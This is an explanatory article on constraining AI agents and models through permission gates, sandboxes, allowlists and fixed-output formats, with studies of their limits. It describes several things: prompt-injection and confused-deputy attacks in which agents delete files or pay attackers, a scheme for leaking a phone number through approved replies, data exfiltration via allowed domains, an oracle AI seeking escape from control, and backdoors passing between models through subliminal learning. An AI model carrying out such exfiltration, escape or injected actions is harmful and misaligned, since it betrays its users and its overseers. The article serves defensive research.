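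GitLab prints a warning about the failure in the job's log, but someone who looks only at the settings could still believe that the limits apply.

An administrator can instead require the sandbox, which makes the job fail if the sandbox can't start. But GitLab only checks that a command called `srt` exists. A project that supplies its own software image or setup script controls what that command does, so GitLab warns that the requirement can't guarantee isolation for such projects. For jobs that may run without a sandbox, GitLab recommends restricting network traffic from outside the job, such as with a firewall on the host computer.

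GitLab runs the setup script outside the sandbox, with the credentials of whoever started the job. GitLab points out that anyone who can edit the project's agent configuration can therefore affect what runs under other people's identities.

### What the limits guarantee

In February 2026, two researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory published a theorem about checks of this kind. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a model that proposes actions in a fixed format, a gate that allows or denies them, and trusted software that carries out the allowed ones. The gate computes a function σ(*a*, *params*, *ctx*), where *a* is the type of action, *params* are its arguments and *ctx* is context such as the user's identity. The theorem states that no output from the model can cause an action outside the permitted set, or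 an action for which σ returns "deny". It has four premises:

- The set of action types is finite. The model chooses from a list, such as the shop's three tools, and can't submit free-form instructions to a privileged tool.
- The decision is deterministic and involves no language model. The same action, arguments and context always produce the same answer, so persuasive text can't change the rule.
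- Mediation is complete, meaning that every privileged action passes through the gate.
- The gate's code is correct, so it computes the σ that the deployer specified.

The conclusion follows almost immediately, since a gate that checks every action and blocks every denied one lets no denied action through. The theorem is still useful because its premises are what a deployer has to establish, and none of them concerns the model's training or good behaviour.

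The guarantee covers only authorisation. Injected text can still influence which permitted action the model proposes and with which arguments. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that a user authorised to send emails can still send harmful ones, and that gates are hard to design. They propose a target of blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, which future tests would have to measure.

Zhang and Zhang prove a related result for agents that change while a permission is in force. Their theorem compares four sets of effects:

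- *B*, the ceiling, contains everything that the user's grant could ever permit. For the refund agent, this might be refunds of up to $200 on the customer's eligible orders.
- *P*, the active authority, is the part of the ceiling currently in force, such as refunds on order 4417.
- Req(*a*) contains the effects that action *a* requests, as the monitor understands them. Here it is one refund of $60.
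- Eff(*S*, *a*) contains the effects that actually occur when the action runs with the system in state *S*.

The theorem connects them in a chain, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

Every protected effect therefore falls within a ceiling the user issued, no matter how the agent has since changed. Zhang and Zhang call this non-amplification. Each part of the chain needs its own premise.

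The condition Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) requires that an action never do more than its request indicates. To enforce Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*, the monitor must compare the request with the active authority *P* before every protected effect, so the agent must be unable to bypass or alter the monitor. *P* ⊆ *B* holds because the monitor always restricts *P* to the part within the ceiling *B*. An agent that delegates work to another agent must pass on no more authority than it has.

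The active authority can grow during a task, for example when the agent performs well. Zhang and Zhang show that if the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, the security guarantee may be no tighter than the ceiling. Suppose the shop starts its agent with a $50 limit and raises it to $200 after a hundred refunds without a complaint. Customers who receive money for false claims have no reason to complain, so an agent that believes everyone would soon reach the higher limit. The shop should budget for the $200 limit from the start.

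### Premises that depend on meaning

A program can check *P* ⊆ *B* and Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* by comparing sets. But to check the premise that a request bounds its real effects, which Zhang and Zhang call a semantic obligation, someone has to know what the code behind the request does. Suppose the shop's payment company changes its service so that a refund also cancels the product's warranty. The call `issue_refund(4417, 60)` is unchanged and still passes the checks, but it now cancels a warranty that nobody authorised the agent to touch.

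The effects of a shell command are even harder to predict. A rule might permit `pytest`, which runs a Python project's tests. As Bouras and colleagues point out, `pytest` loads the project's code, so the permitted command can run whatever that code contains.

No program can work out the exact effects of every possible command, so Zhang and Zhang require the monitor to overestimate them. It blocks an action if anything the action might do is outside the permitted limits. This preserves the guarantee but also blocks some harmless actions.

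A sandbox provides such an overestimate without analyzing the command. If the operating system confines commands to one folder and two hosts, the monitor can treat each one as a request to do anything in that folder and with those hosts. The premise then holds as long as "effects" means file changes and network connections. That definition excludes what a host does with the data it receives and what happens when a colleague later runs a file that the agent changed, so someone still has to decide whether those consequences matter.

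Complete mediation also requires judgment, because someone has to decide which effects need protection and find every route to them. A gate on `issue_refund` protects the shop's money only if no other tool can give money away. If the shop later adds a tool that issues vouchers, the agent could use it to give away money without passing through the gate, even though the gate still works correctly.

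Such changes also have to be reported to the monitor. In Zhang and Zhang's example, an agent acquires a network tool without this being reported, and can then repeat an unauthorised transmission without limit.

The correctness premise has a similar limitation. A programmer can test whether the gate computes the specified σ, and may be able to prove that it does, but neither can show that σ expresses what the shop wanted.

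### Judgments made when the limit is drawn

The people who write the lists of permitted tools, commands and hosts can misjudge what each item makes possible.

Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, including `ls`, `cat` and `git status`, without asking for permission. Whether reading is harmless depends on what else the agent can do. `cat` prints the contents of a file, and Anthropic warns that any arrangement with network access can leak data the agent can read. CapScope has a similar weakness because its ordinary reading commands may inspect files outside an agent's permitted folders. Bouras and colleagues therefore say it doesn't protect confidentiality by itself.

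The shop also has to judge the refund agent's tools in combination. `look_up_order` looks like the safest of the three because it doesn't change the shop's records, but without a limit on order numbers, the agent could read one customer's address and email it to another.

Judging a command requires knowing what the program it runs can do. One of Anthropic's example rules allows any command that ends in `--version`. Most programs print their version number when given this flag, but nothing forces a program to follow that convention.

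Narrow rules also take effort to maintain. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes spending a week on allowlist patterns for Claude Code. Claude Code often chained several commands together and asked for approval even when separate rules allowed each part. The developer eventually allowed all commands except a few dangerous ones. This replaced the allowlist with a denylist, which permits any dangerous command the developer didn't think of.

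Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written a rule allowing shell commands. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. Anthropic considers these rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that permits `python` with any arguments permits almost anything the user's account can do.

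Anthropic doesn't say which group the 5% and 43% refer to. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule effectively removed the limit. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about half of those people did, which is 24% of active users.

Anthropic published these figures while promoting a mode that replaces approval prompts with a classifier, so it had an interest in showing that manual rules work badly. The figures are still informative because they come from users' settings rather than their opinions. But these users were mostly configuring an agent for their own work, and a company that deploys one for customers might be more careful. The new mode ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, since they would let commands skip the classifier.

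Letting an agent contact a network host requires a judgment about everything that people can do through that host. By default, GitLab's sandbox lets agents contact only the local machine, the GitLab site and GitLab's agent service. An optional setting adds well over a hundred domains, mostly sources of software packages and development tools. GitLab warns that agents could also use these domains to send data out. Some, such as GitHub and Amazon's file storage, accept uploads from anyone with an account.

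A filter that checks only the domain can't distinguish downloads from uploads. Anthropic says that its network filter restricts domains but does not otherwise inspect traffic, and that users are responsible for allowing only domains they trust. A developer who allows GitHub so that an agent can download a library may therefore also let it upload the company's code.

An organisation also has to decide who may make these judgments. GitLab lets administrators choose whether individual projects can add permitted domains. If they can't, any additions they make have no effect, but they can still block more domains. NVIDIA recommends that companies ban access to critical files and let no user override the ban. The agent could read and write freely within the workspace, except for configuration files. The company could permit specific exceptions elsewhere, and any other action would need a person's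 approval each time.

Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing the ceiling in their theorem. A higher ceiling interrupts useful work less often but weakens the guarantee. If the shop raised its limit from $200 to $250, the agent could refund the broken $240 table in full, but the possible loss on every order of $250 or more would rise by $50.

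## Limits on form: fixed inputs and fixed outputs

Some AI systems have no tools for the deployer to restrict. A program that reads a scan and returns a result affects the world only through what people do with the result, so the deployer mainly limits its inputs and outputs. A deployer can limit an agent's messages in the same way. The shop could replace its free-text complaint box with a form and let the refund agent answer customers only with prewritten replies.

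### What a format check can establish

A schema for inputs works like a schema for tool calls. The shop's form might require an order number, a reason from a drop-down menu and a photograph. A program can confirm that the order exists, that the reason is on the menu and that the file is an image, but not that the photograph shows the customer's lamp.

A metadata filter checks the labels attached to a file rather than its contents. Hospitals store scans in the DICOM format, which gives each file a header with tags for facts such as the scanner's model and the body part examined. A hospital can use these tags to send a file to an AI model for chest X-rays only if its body-part tag reads "CHEST". *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends validation tools that catch missing required attributes and out-of-range values. Such tools can't catch a chest image mislabeled "HAND", because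 "HAND" is a valid value.

For outputs, the software can discard an answer that breaks the required format and ask the model again, or it can prevent such answers. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. In constrained decoding, before each token is chosen, a program removes every option that could not lead to a valid answer. The program follows a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. A grammar can allow something open-ended, such as any correctly formatted data record, or only a short list of answers.

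Constrained decoding guarantees that a finished answer has the right form, but it can force a bad answer. If the only options are "damaged" and "not damaged", a model given a blurred photograph still has to choose one. A list of options therefore usually needs an entry for cases the system can't judge.

### Conditions for an eye-screening system

EyeArt is a program that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the retina. The US medical regulator, the FDA (2023), cleared it with indications for use that limit it to three camera models and to adults who have been diagnosed with diabetes but not previously with diabetic retinopathy. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* sets similar conditions for a competing product, LumineticsCore, and also excludes patients who are pregnant or who report symptoms such as blurred vision.

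A program can check part of each condition:

| Condition | What a program can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted camera (both products) | The camera model in the file's header | Whether the header is right |
| Adult (both) | The date of birth on record | Whether the record belongs to this patient |
| Two suitable images per eye (EyeArt) | The number of images and their resolution | Whether one image centres on the optic nerve and the other on the macula |
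| Diagnosis of diabetes (both) | An entry in the patient's record | Whether the diagnosis was right |
| No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy (both) | The absence of such an entry | Whether another clinic made the diagnosis |
| No visual symptoms (LumineticsCore) | The patient's answer on a questionnaire | Whether the patient noticed and reported the symptoms |

The conditions about diagnosis depend on a semantic judgment that a doctor has already made. Once the doctor has recorded the diagnosis, a program can look it up. A missing entry is weaker evidence, because the patient may have been diagnosed elsewhere. For symptoms, the patient has to make the judgment, such as whether tired eyes after a day at a screen count as blurred vision.

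Even a condition on age must be stated as a number before a program can check it. The FDA (2018) authorised LumineticsCore, then named IDx-DR, for "adults", and Digital Diagnostics gives the age as 22 years or older.

The list of cameras is an allowlist, and the manufacturer had to produce clinical evidence to extend it. The previous version of EyeArt supported only two Canon models. To add a Topcon model, the manufacturer tested the software at six sites and compared its results with those of expert graders, who worked from more detailed photographs. EyeArt detected more than mild retinopathy in 70 of 73 affected eyes using Canon images (95.9%) and 68 of 72 using Topcon images (94.4%). A hospital's software only has to check the camera's name against the list, and this check is useful because the study had already measured EyeArt's accuracy with the added camera.

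The study excluded people with persistent visual impairment and those with a history of certain eye treatments. EyeArt's indications for use omit these exclusions. A hospital could therefore enforce every condition in the indications and still screen patients unlike those in the study.

### How often image tags are wrong

Routing images by body-part tag works only if the tag matches the picture. In *Quality of DICOM header information for image categorization*, Gueld, Kohnen and colleagues (2002) tested this on images from four scanners at Aachen University Hospital. False tag entries put 90 of 580 images (15.5%) in the wrong category. In a second check a year later, the error rate was 15.3% in 562 images.

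Most of these errors arose when hospital staff chose a scanner protocol meant for another part of the body because it gave a better picture. These preset protocols controlled the imaging but also filled in the tags, which staff did not correct afterwards. *Zero-shot System for Automatic Body Region Detection* (2026) lists other sources of error, including manual entry and naming conventions that differ between institutions.

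Newer studies still find many errors in the body-part tag, though the rate varies between hospitals. Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, had two radiologists check labels derived from the tag. The radiologists changed 3.9% of the labels on 297,846 X-ray images at one institution and 12.8% of those on 91,490 at another. A hospital that wants to route images by this tag would therefore need to measure its own error rate.

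Missing and inconsistent tags are also common. *Standardizing DICOM annotation* (Cheng, Fabel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20,876 X-ray images from a German university hospital. Of these, 13% had no body-part entry, and the rest used 116 non-standard labels, which a radiologist reduced to 36 standard terms. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) looked for the direction of the X-ray beam in a different header field. Only 56.5% of 22,274 images had the direction there, and 2.9% of those entries would have mislabelled a side view as a frontal one.

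A filter that accepts only images tagged "CHEST" refuses an image without a tag, so someone has to route it manually. But if a hand X-ray is wrongly tagged "CHEST", the filter sends it to the chest model without any warning. The error rates above don't measure how often this happens, because they also include other tagging mistakes, such as those that would make the filter refuse a chest image.

A hospital can instead use a classifier on the image itself. The classifier that Mitsuyama and colleagues trained was right on 98.5% of images from the institution where the radiologists had changed 12.8% of the tag-based labels. *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* (2026) found no body-part errors in 422 reviewed images of chests, necks and knees, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%. The tool did assign the wrong view to seven of the 182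 knee images. Because the classifier makes a semantic judgment about each image, the hospital relies on one model to control which images reach another.

Tags and classifiers can also be used to check each other. Cheng and colleagues searched their collection for breast images and found 165 that both the tag and their classifier labelled as breast. All 165 were correct, and they made up 98.7% of the breast images. Requiring both to agree works well when they make different mistakes, but it misses a few images that only one of them labels correctly.

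### Twelve answers or a hundred characters

An output schema can look strict and still allow almost anything. Suppose the shop is considering two designs for the refund agent's emails. In the first, the agent picks one of twelve prewritten replies, and the shop's software fills in the order number and amount. In the second, the agent writes a 100-character message, well under the 160-character limit of a standard text message.

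The shop's manager can read all twelve replies before the agent goes live. For the second design, an ordinary English keyboard offers 95 characters, including the space, so the number of possible messages is

95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹⁷

A computer that checked a billion messages a second would need about 2 × 10¹⁸¹ years to go through them all. Most would be gibberish, but no program can filter it out and leave a list short enough to read. The rest would include false promises, insults and links to fraudulent websites. The body of `send_email` is a free-text field of this kind, so the agent can write such messages inside a permitted tool call.

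The menu stays small only if the model can't add to it. If one reply read "Your refund is delayed because ___" and the model filled in the blank, the manager would again be unable to read every possible message.

### Armstrong and O'Rourke's fixed list

Researchers proposed fixed lists for systems much more dangerous than a refund agent. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape human control, and that at least one possible answer would persuade or trick people into releasing it. An oracle free to write any answer would give such an answer.

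Their low-bandwidth oracle can give only answers from a list *L*. The designers try to ensure that no answer on the list could lead to the oracle's release. They can choose the answers individually, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the oracle may answer only "yes" or "no".

The list limits the harm an answer can do to its reader, but it does not make the answer true. For that, Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on a reward. In one of their examples, *L* is a list of companies and the question is which one's shares will perform best over the next week. After the week ends, the oracle receives

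R(*o*) = (|*L*| − r(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

where |*L*| is the number of companies and r(*o*) is the rank that the chosen company *o* achieved. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that even if every answer in a list *L* is safe, the pairs of answers in *L* × *L* may not be.

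For example, a question might have 1,024 possible answers when the designers trust only messages of up to 5 bits, or 32 possibilities. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the other half, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. This is safe if people can verify the first half and reward the first oracle before they start the second. But if people can judge only the combined answer, each oracle could contribute half of a dangerous message, and both would gain if it helped them escape. The design therefore suits questions that people can break into parts and verify one at a time.

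The shop's menu has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent could read other customers' records, and an attacker injected an instruction to choose reply 1 for the digit 1, reply 2 for the digit 2, and so on. The agent could then reveal a ten-digit telephone number in ten replies, each of which the manager had approved. Limiting the number of replies per customer would help, as would denying the agent access to other customers' records.

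Some answers also change the outcome they predict. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing may word its answer to make it a self-fulfilling prophecy. A fixed list of answers removes that freedom, but naming a company could still lead investors to buy its shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend "top answer preserving" questions, for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives an answer.

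### When vetting the list is enough

Vetting a list of outputs is enough if every item is acceptable in every situation where the system might choose it, and if any sequence of items is acceptable too. "We have received your message and will reply within two days" meets this standard, provided the shop does reply. "Your claim does not qualify for a refund" is acceptable only for some claims, so vetting the sentence itself is not enough.

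Medical results usually depend on the patient in the same way. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reports that IDx-DR returned one of two fixed results, either a referral to an eye specialist or a negative result with a recommendation to screen again in twelve months. Each is appropriate for some patients. In a trial of more than 900 adults, the software detected 87.3% of those with the disease (its sensitivity). At that rate, 127 of every 1,000 people with the disease would receive the negative result and might wait a year for another test.

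No one could have found these errors by reading the two messages. But a fixed list makes them easier to study, because researchers only had to count how often each result was right. Counting errors would have been harder if the software had written a different paragraph of advice for each patient.

### A valid score that measured the wrong thing

US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The software gives each patient a risk score, and a program can easily check that the score is a number in the permitted range. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product whose scores would pass such a check. The product reaches 70 million patients a year, according to *dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study.

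Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, whereas the two groups should have been about equally sick if the score measured need. Removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was that the software predicted future health care costs, which its developers had used as a substitute for future health needs. Because of unequal access to care, the US health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients who are equally sick. A Black patient could therefore be seriously ill and still have a low predicted cost.

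According to the slides, the software predicted costs accurately, so comparing its predictions with patients' later bills would have made it look reliable. To find the fault, the researchers needed information about illness, which was in neither the score nor the bills. They also had to compare many patients, because no single score looked wrong. A program could repeat their comparison now that they have defined it, but a person first had to notice that cost and need are different and decide that the score should follow need.

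### Number sequences that passed on a preference

The second case concerns outputs that other models read. Developers often train one model, the student, on text from another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and largely follow it in their own experiments:

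1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats. The teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards every continuation that has the wrong format or contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators.
3. The researchers train the student on the remaining sequences, without showing it the system prompt.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

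The student sometimes names cats much more often than before, although its training data contained only numbers. The filter worked as intended, and a person reading the sequences would also have found nothing about cats.

A favourite animal is a harmless trait, but others may not be. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed between models in the same way. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The paper also notes that the original result requires teacher and student to share a base model, the model from which developers made both.

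How often the teacher uses each number partly explains the transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested this with variants of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The researchers counted the first number in each of the teacher's continuations and replaced every number in the training sequences with a random draw from those counts. This destroyed the order of the teacher's numbers but kept their approximate frequencies. Training on the new sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer across four traits and three model variants, after adjustment for a control group.

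A filter that examines one sequence at a time can't detect a pattern in how often numbers appear across the dataset, because every individual number is allowed. A program could compare these frequencies with those from an ordinary model, but it would have no obvious way to identify which differences encode a love of cats, which encode something dangerous and which mean nothing.

Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a fragile product of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by freezing the model's original weights and learning a small correction to them. A setting called rank controls the size of the correction. In their tests on open models, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

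The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, this rose to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. When both training and testing used a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT", the figure reached 97.9% at rank 8.

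These results suggest that accidental transfer is less likely for developers who train all of a model's weights. They are less reassuring for the many developers who use LoRA and keep the same system prompt throughout. It is also unclear how the results apply to OpenAI's training service, where Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its method.

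Other studies suggest that testing students for the teacher's trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students also pick up traits similar to the teacher's, so a test for one exact preference could miss a related one. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output. When the first student picked up the trait, the trait faded only slowly over later generations.

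A developer can also check where training data came from. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, so a developer could refuse data from any model that shares the student's base. A program can enforce this rule if the data comes with a reliable record of its source. The rule would probably lower the risk without removing it, because *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a study in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different architectures.

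## How harm arises from permitted actions

The refund agent's checks let through a false claim for the $60 lamp. A short proof shows that rewriting the checks won't help as long as they examine only the tool call.

Let *T* be a test that receives an observation *o* and answers "admit" or "block". Suppose two situations produce the same observation:

1. In situation *x*, the lamp arrived cracked. The test sees *o*(*x*) = `issue_refund(4417, 60)`.
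2. In situation *y*, the lamp arrived intact and the customer is lying. The test sees *o*(*y*) = `issue_refund(4417, 60)`.
3. Since *o*(*x*) = *o*(*y*), it follows that *T*(*o*(*x*)) = *T*(*o*(*y*)). The test admits both refunds or blocks both.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because the test would then admit both refunds with the same probability. A cleverer test doesn't help either, because the proof doesn't depend on how *T* works. It applies equally to a comparison of two numbers, a trained classifier and a human reviewer who sees only the call. To separate the two situations, the shop has to give the test something that differs between them, such as a photograph. The test may still fail if the dishonest customer sends a picture of someone else's broken lamp.

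According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a monitor can avoid this problem, stopping every violation and nothing else, if the deployer can list the harmful actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop any of them. A rule against calling tools that aren't on an approved list meets these conditions, but a rule against paying false claims does not, because the same action also pays honest claims.

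A monitor that sees more than the call may still block both authorised and unauthorised actions. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested a monitor called AgentWatcher on 24 actions that the user had authorised and 24 that the user had not. When outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of the authorised actions and 21 of the unauthorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48. In a separate test of 200 inputs, the monitor cut successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but it also cut the agent's rate of useful work from 60% to 28%.

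### Residual harm

If a check admits both honest and false claims, the deployer needs to know how much harm gets through. Residual harm is the expected harm of an action given that the check passed:

*R* = E[*H* | pass]

Here *H* is the loss from one action. Suppose the shop pays 1,000 claims of $60 each and 20 of them are false. The loss is $60 for a false claim and nothing for an honest one, so *R* = 0.02 × $60 = $1.20 per refund.

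The shop can compare this with the cost of blocking. Let *p* be the share of claims that are false, *h* the cost of paying a false one, and *b* the cost of refusing an honest one. Admitting all the claims is cheaper than blocking them all when

*p* × *h* < (1 − *p*) × *b*

If refusing an honest customer costs the shop $30 in lost business, blocking everyone would cost 0.98 × $30 = $29.40 per claim, far more than the $1.20 per claim it costs to admit everyone. At these costs, the shop should admit the claims as long as fewer than a third are false. Even the best available limit can therefore allow harm that the shop could predict.

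*R* rises with *p*, for example if word spreads that the agent believes any story about breakage.

*Ajar* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on how often anyone attacks. It takes the calls that a task does not need, weights each by the damage it could do, and calculates the weighted share that a defence allows. A deployer could calculate this before launch, when it has no record of real attacks. But the measure doesn't predict losses, because a call that nobody attempts counts as much as an equally damaging one that attackers attempt every day.

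### The loss from 500 false claims

Suppose someone posts online that the shop's agent grants refunds for false damage claims, and 500 customers with eligible orders of $200 or more falsely report damage. The agent refunds each of them $200, so the shop loses $100,000, even though every refund is for a real order, goes to the right customer and stays within the $200 ceiling.

A daily budget of $5,000 would protect the shop mainly by giving its staff time to act. It would stop the payments each day after 25 refunds of $200, so the shop would lose at most $15,000 if an employee noticed the pattern at the end of the third day. If nobody noticed, the agent could still pay all 500 claims in 20 days, and the loss would again be $100,000.

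Neither limit can be used to identify a false claim. Once false claims have used up the day's budget, the software refuses even a customer whose lamp really is broken. Lowering the budget would make this more common. If honest claims normally total $3,600 a day, a $5,000 budget leaves room for seven false claims of $200, but with a $3,000 budget the software would turn away honest customers even on a day without fraud.

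### Agreeing to harm and carrying it out

To estimate residual harm, a deployer also has to decide what counts as harm. An agent may agree to an attacker's request without carrying it out, or cause damage without having agreed to anything. Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeClawBench*, measured these outcomes separately, using 600 tasks that each contained an attack. They tested five models under four system prompts, from one with no added security instructions to one with a long security policy. This gave 12,000 combinations of task, model and prompt. They recorded three outcomes:

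- Acceptance. A language model judged whether the agent's answer went along with the attacker's goal.
- Evidence of harm. For each answer that did, an audit looked for something concrete, such as a secret in the text or a commitment to an unsafe action.
- Sandbox harm. In a separate run with working tools, a program checked whether the agent had made harmful changes to files, emails, databases or other stores.

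Without added security instructions, the agents went along with the attacker in 840 of 3,000 answers. The audit found evidence of harm in 504 of these and only agreement in the other 336. In the sandbox, 124 of 3,000 runs caused harm.

Across all 12,000 combinations, 347 sandbox runs caused harm, and in 291 of these the judge had passed the matching text answer. Most harms would fall in that group anyway, because the judge passed 10,166 of the 12,000 answers. The rate of sandbox harm was 2.9% where the answer had passed and 3.1% where it had failed, so the judge's verdict hardly predicted sandbox harm.

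Tian and colleagues warn against concluding that the judge missed harm in the text it read. The text answers and sandbox runs came from separate model calls with different prompts and tools, so an agent may have behaved differently in each. The results are still a reason not to rely on an agent's text answers to estimate the harm it will do with tools.

### The same call for a different purpose or principal

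Permitted actions can cause harm in at least five ways, and a check would need different information to catch each one. In the most direct, the call is the same as a legitimate one but its purpose differs, as with the false refund. The principal, the person or system whose authority the agent is using, can also differ. Security researchers call an agent a confused deputy when someone without authority induces it to use authority it legitimately holds.

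Ordinary permissions don't record enough to prevent this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses OAuth, a common standard that lets one program act on a user's account at another service. An OAuth permission such as `email.send` doesn't specify the task, the recipient, what the email may contain or who requested it. To catch a confused deputy, a check would have to trace a request to its source and determine what that source was entitled to ask for. To catch a lying customer, it would also need evidence about the lamp, because customers are entitled to report damage.

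*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested how well mechanical checks can stop confused deputies. Three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) managed files in a sandbox, and two checks ran outside the models. A signature check let a record reach the model only if it carried a valid cryptographic signature. A deletion gate allowed a deletion only if the software had issued a token for it. In the deputy trials, the token covered a single folder. The models never saw the tokens.

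In the deputy trials, a record with a valid signature asked the model to delete files. This represents a trusted system that signs text without noticing that an attacker wrote it. Leong ran 1,350 trials in all:

| Scenario | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record | 750 | The signature check rejected all of them before the model ran |
| Signed record requests a deletion, no token | 150 | The gate blocked all 123 attempts |
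| Token for one folder, target outside it | 36 | The gate blocked all 31 attempts |
| Token for one folder, path that climbs out of it | 36 | The gate blocked all 21 attempts |
| Token for one folder, link that leads out of it | 36 | The gate blocked all 34 attempts |
| Token for one folder, target inside it | 42 | The model deleted files in 31 trials |
| Owner approves a deletion inside the folder | 150 | The model deleted files in 120 trials |
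| Harmless request to list or archive files | 150 | The model called at least one tool in 146 trials |

No trial removed a file outside a token's scope. The links were the hardest of these cases for the gate because each of the 34 paths appeared to lead inside the permitted folder. A check that read only the path would have allowed them all. The gate blocked them because it followed each link to its destination.

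When the attacker's text named a target inside the folder, deletions went ahead in 31 of 42 trials (74%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 85%). Leong explains that "the policy cannot distinguish an induced in-scope request from a wanted one." The owner's deletions went ahead only slightly more often, in 80% of trials. A 500-token limit on each model response lowered both rates by cutting off many of Claude's calls. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, deletions went ahead in 36 of 42 trials for the attacker and 144 of 150 for the owner.

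Leong describes the checks as deterministic by construction, so the absence of deletions outside the scope mostly confirms that the code worked as written. This result doesn't measure how well the checks would withstand an attacker who adapts to them. The 750 trials that the signature check ended also provide no information about the models. The 31 deletions inside the folder did depend on the models' behavior, but the sample is small, since the 150 trials with a folder token used only sixteen attack texts.

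Other researchers would also have trouble checking the work. The corrected version of October 2026 includes no code, data or prompts. It withdraws the earlier version's claims that these were public and that the author had notified the models' vendors. No person has independently replicated the numbers.

### When the task's own tools are enough for the attack

The harm a confused deputy can do depends on which tools it has, so deployers often remove the tools that a task doesn't need. *AgentDojo* (2024), an early and widely used test of prompt injection, has 97 user tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel, and 629 test cases that combine a user task with an attack hidden in material the agent reads. It also included a tool filter, which has the model choose the tools that the task requires before the agent reads anything untrusted, and blocks all others.

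The filter reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It worked well in the many cases where the user wanted the agent to read something, such as an inbox, and the attacker wanted it to send something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools that the user's task required were also enough to carry out the attack, so the filter could not help. If all the remaining successful attacks came from those cases, about 44% of the attacks in them succeeded. That is close to the 47.7% success rate of a similar attack on the undefended agent, which is consistent with the filter giving no protection in those cases.

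Later results are broadly similar. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the filter's results for 76 tasks from AgentDojo's published logs and found that 6.5% of attacks succeeded. *NOMOS* (2026) ran the filter again on one set of AgentDojo tasks, and 11.8% of attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, the filter lowered the task completion rate by 20.8 percentage points because it removed tools that the tasks needed. In the same tests, a gate that decided on each tool call separately let no attacks through and lowered completion by 8.3 points.

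*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) adapted three AgentDojo banking tasks, including paying a bill. The agent read the injected text in four of six attacked runs without a defence, and it sent money to the attacker in all four. The result was the same in six runs with a scanner that screened tool results for injections. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates why filtering an agent's tools can't solve the problem. An agent that pays bills needs a tool for sending money, and that tool can also send money to an attacker.

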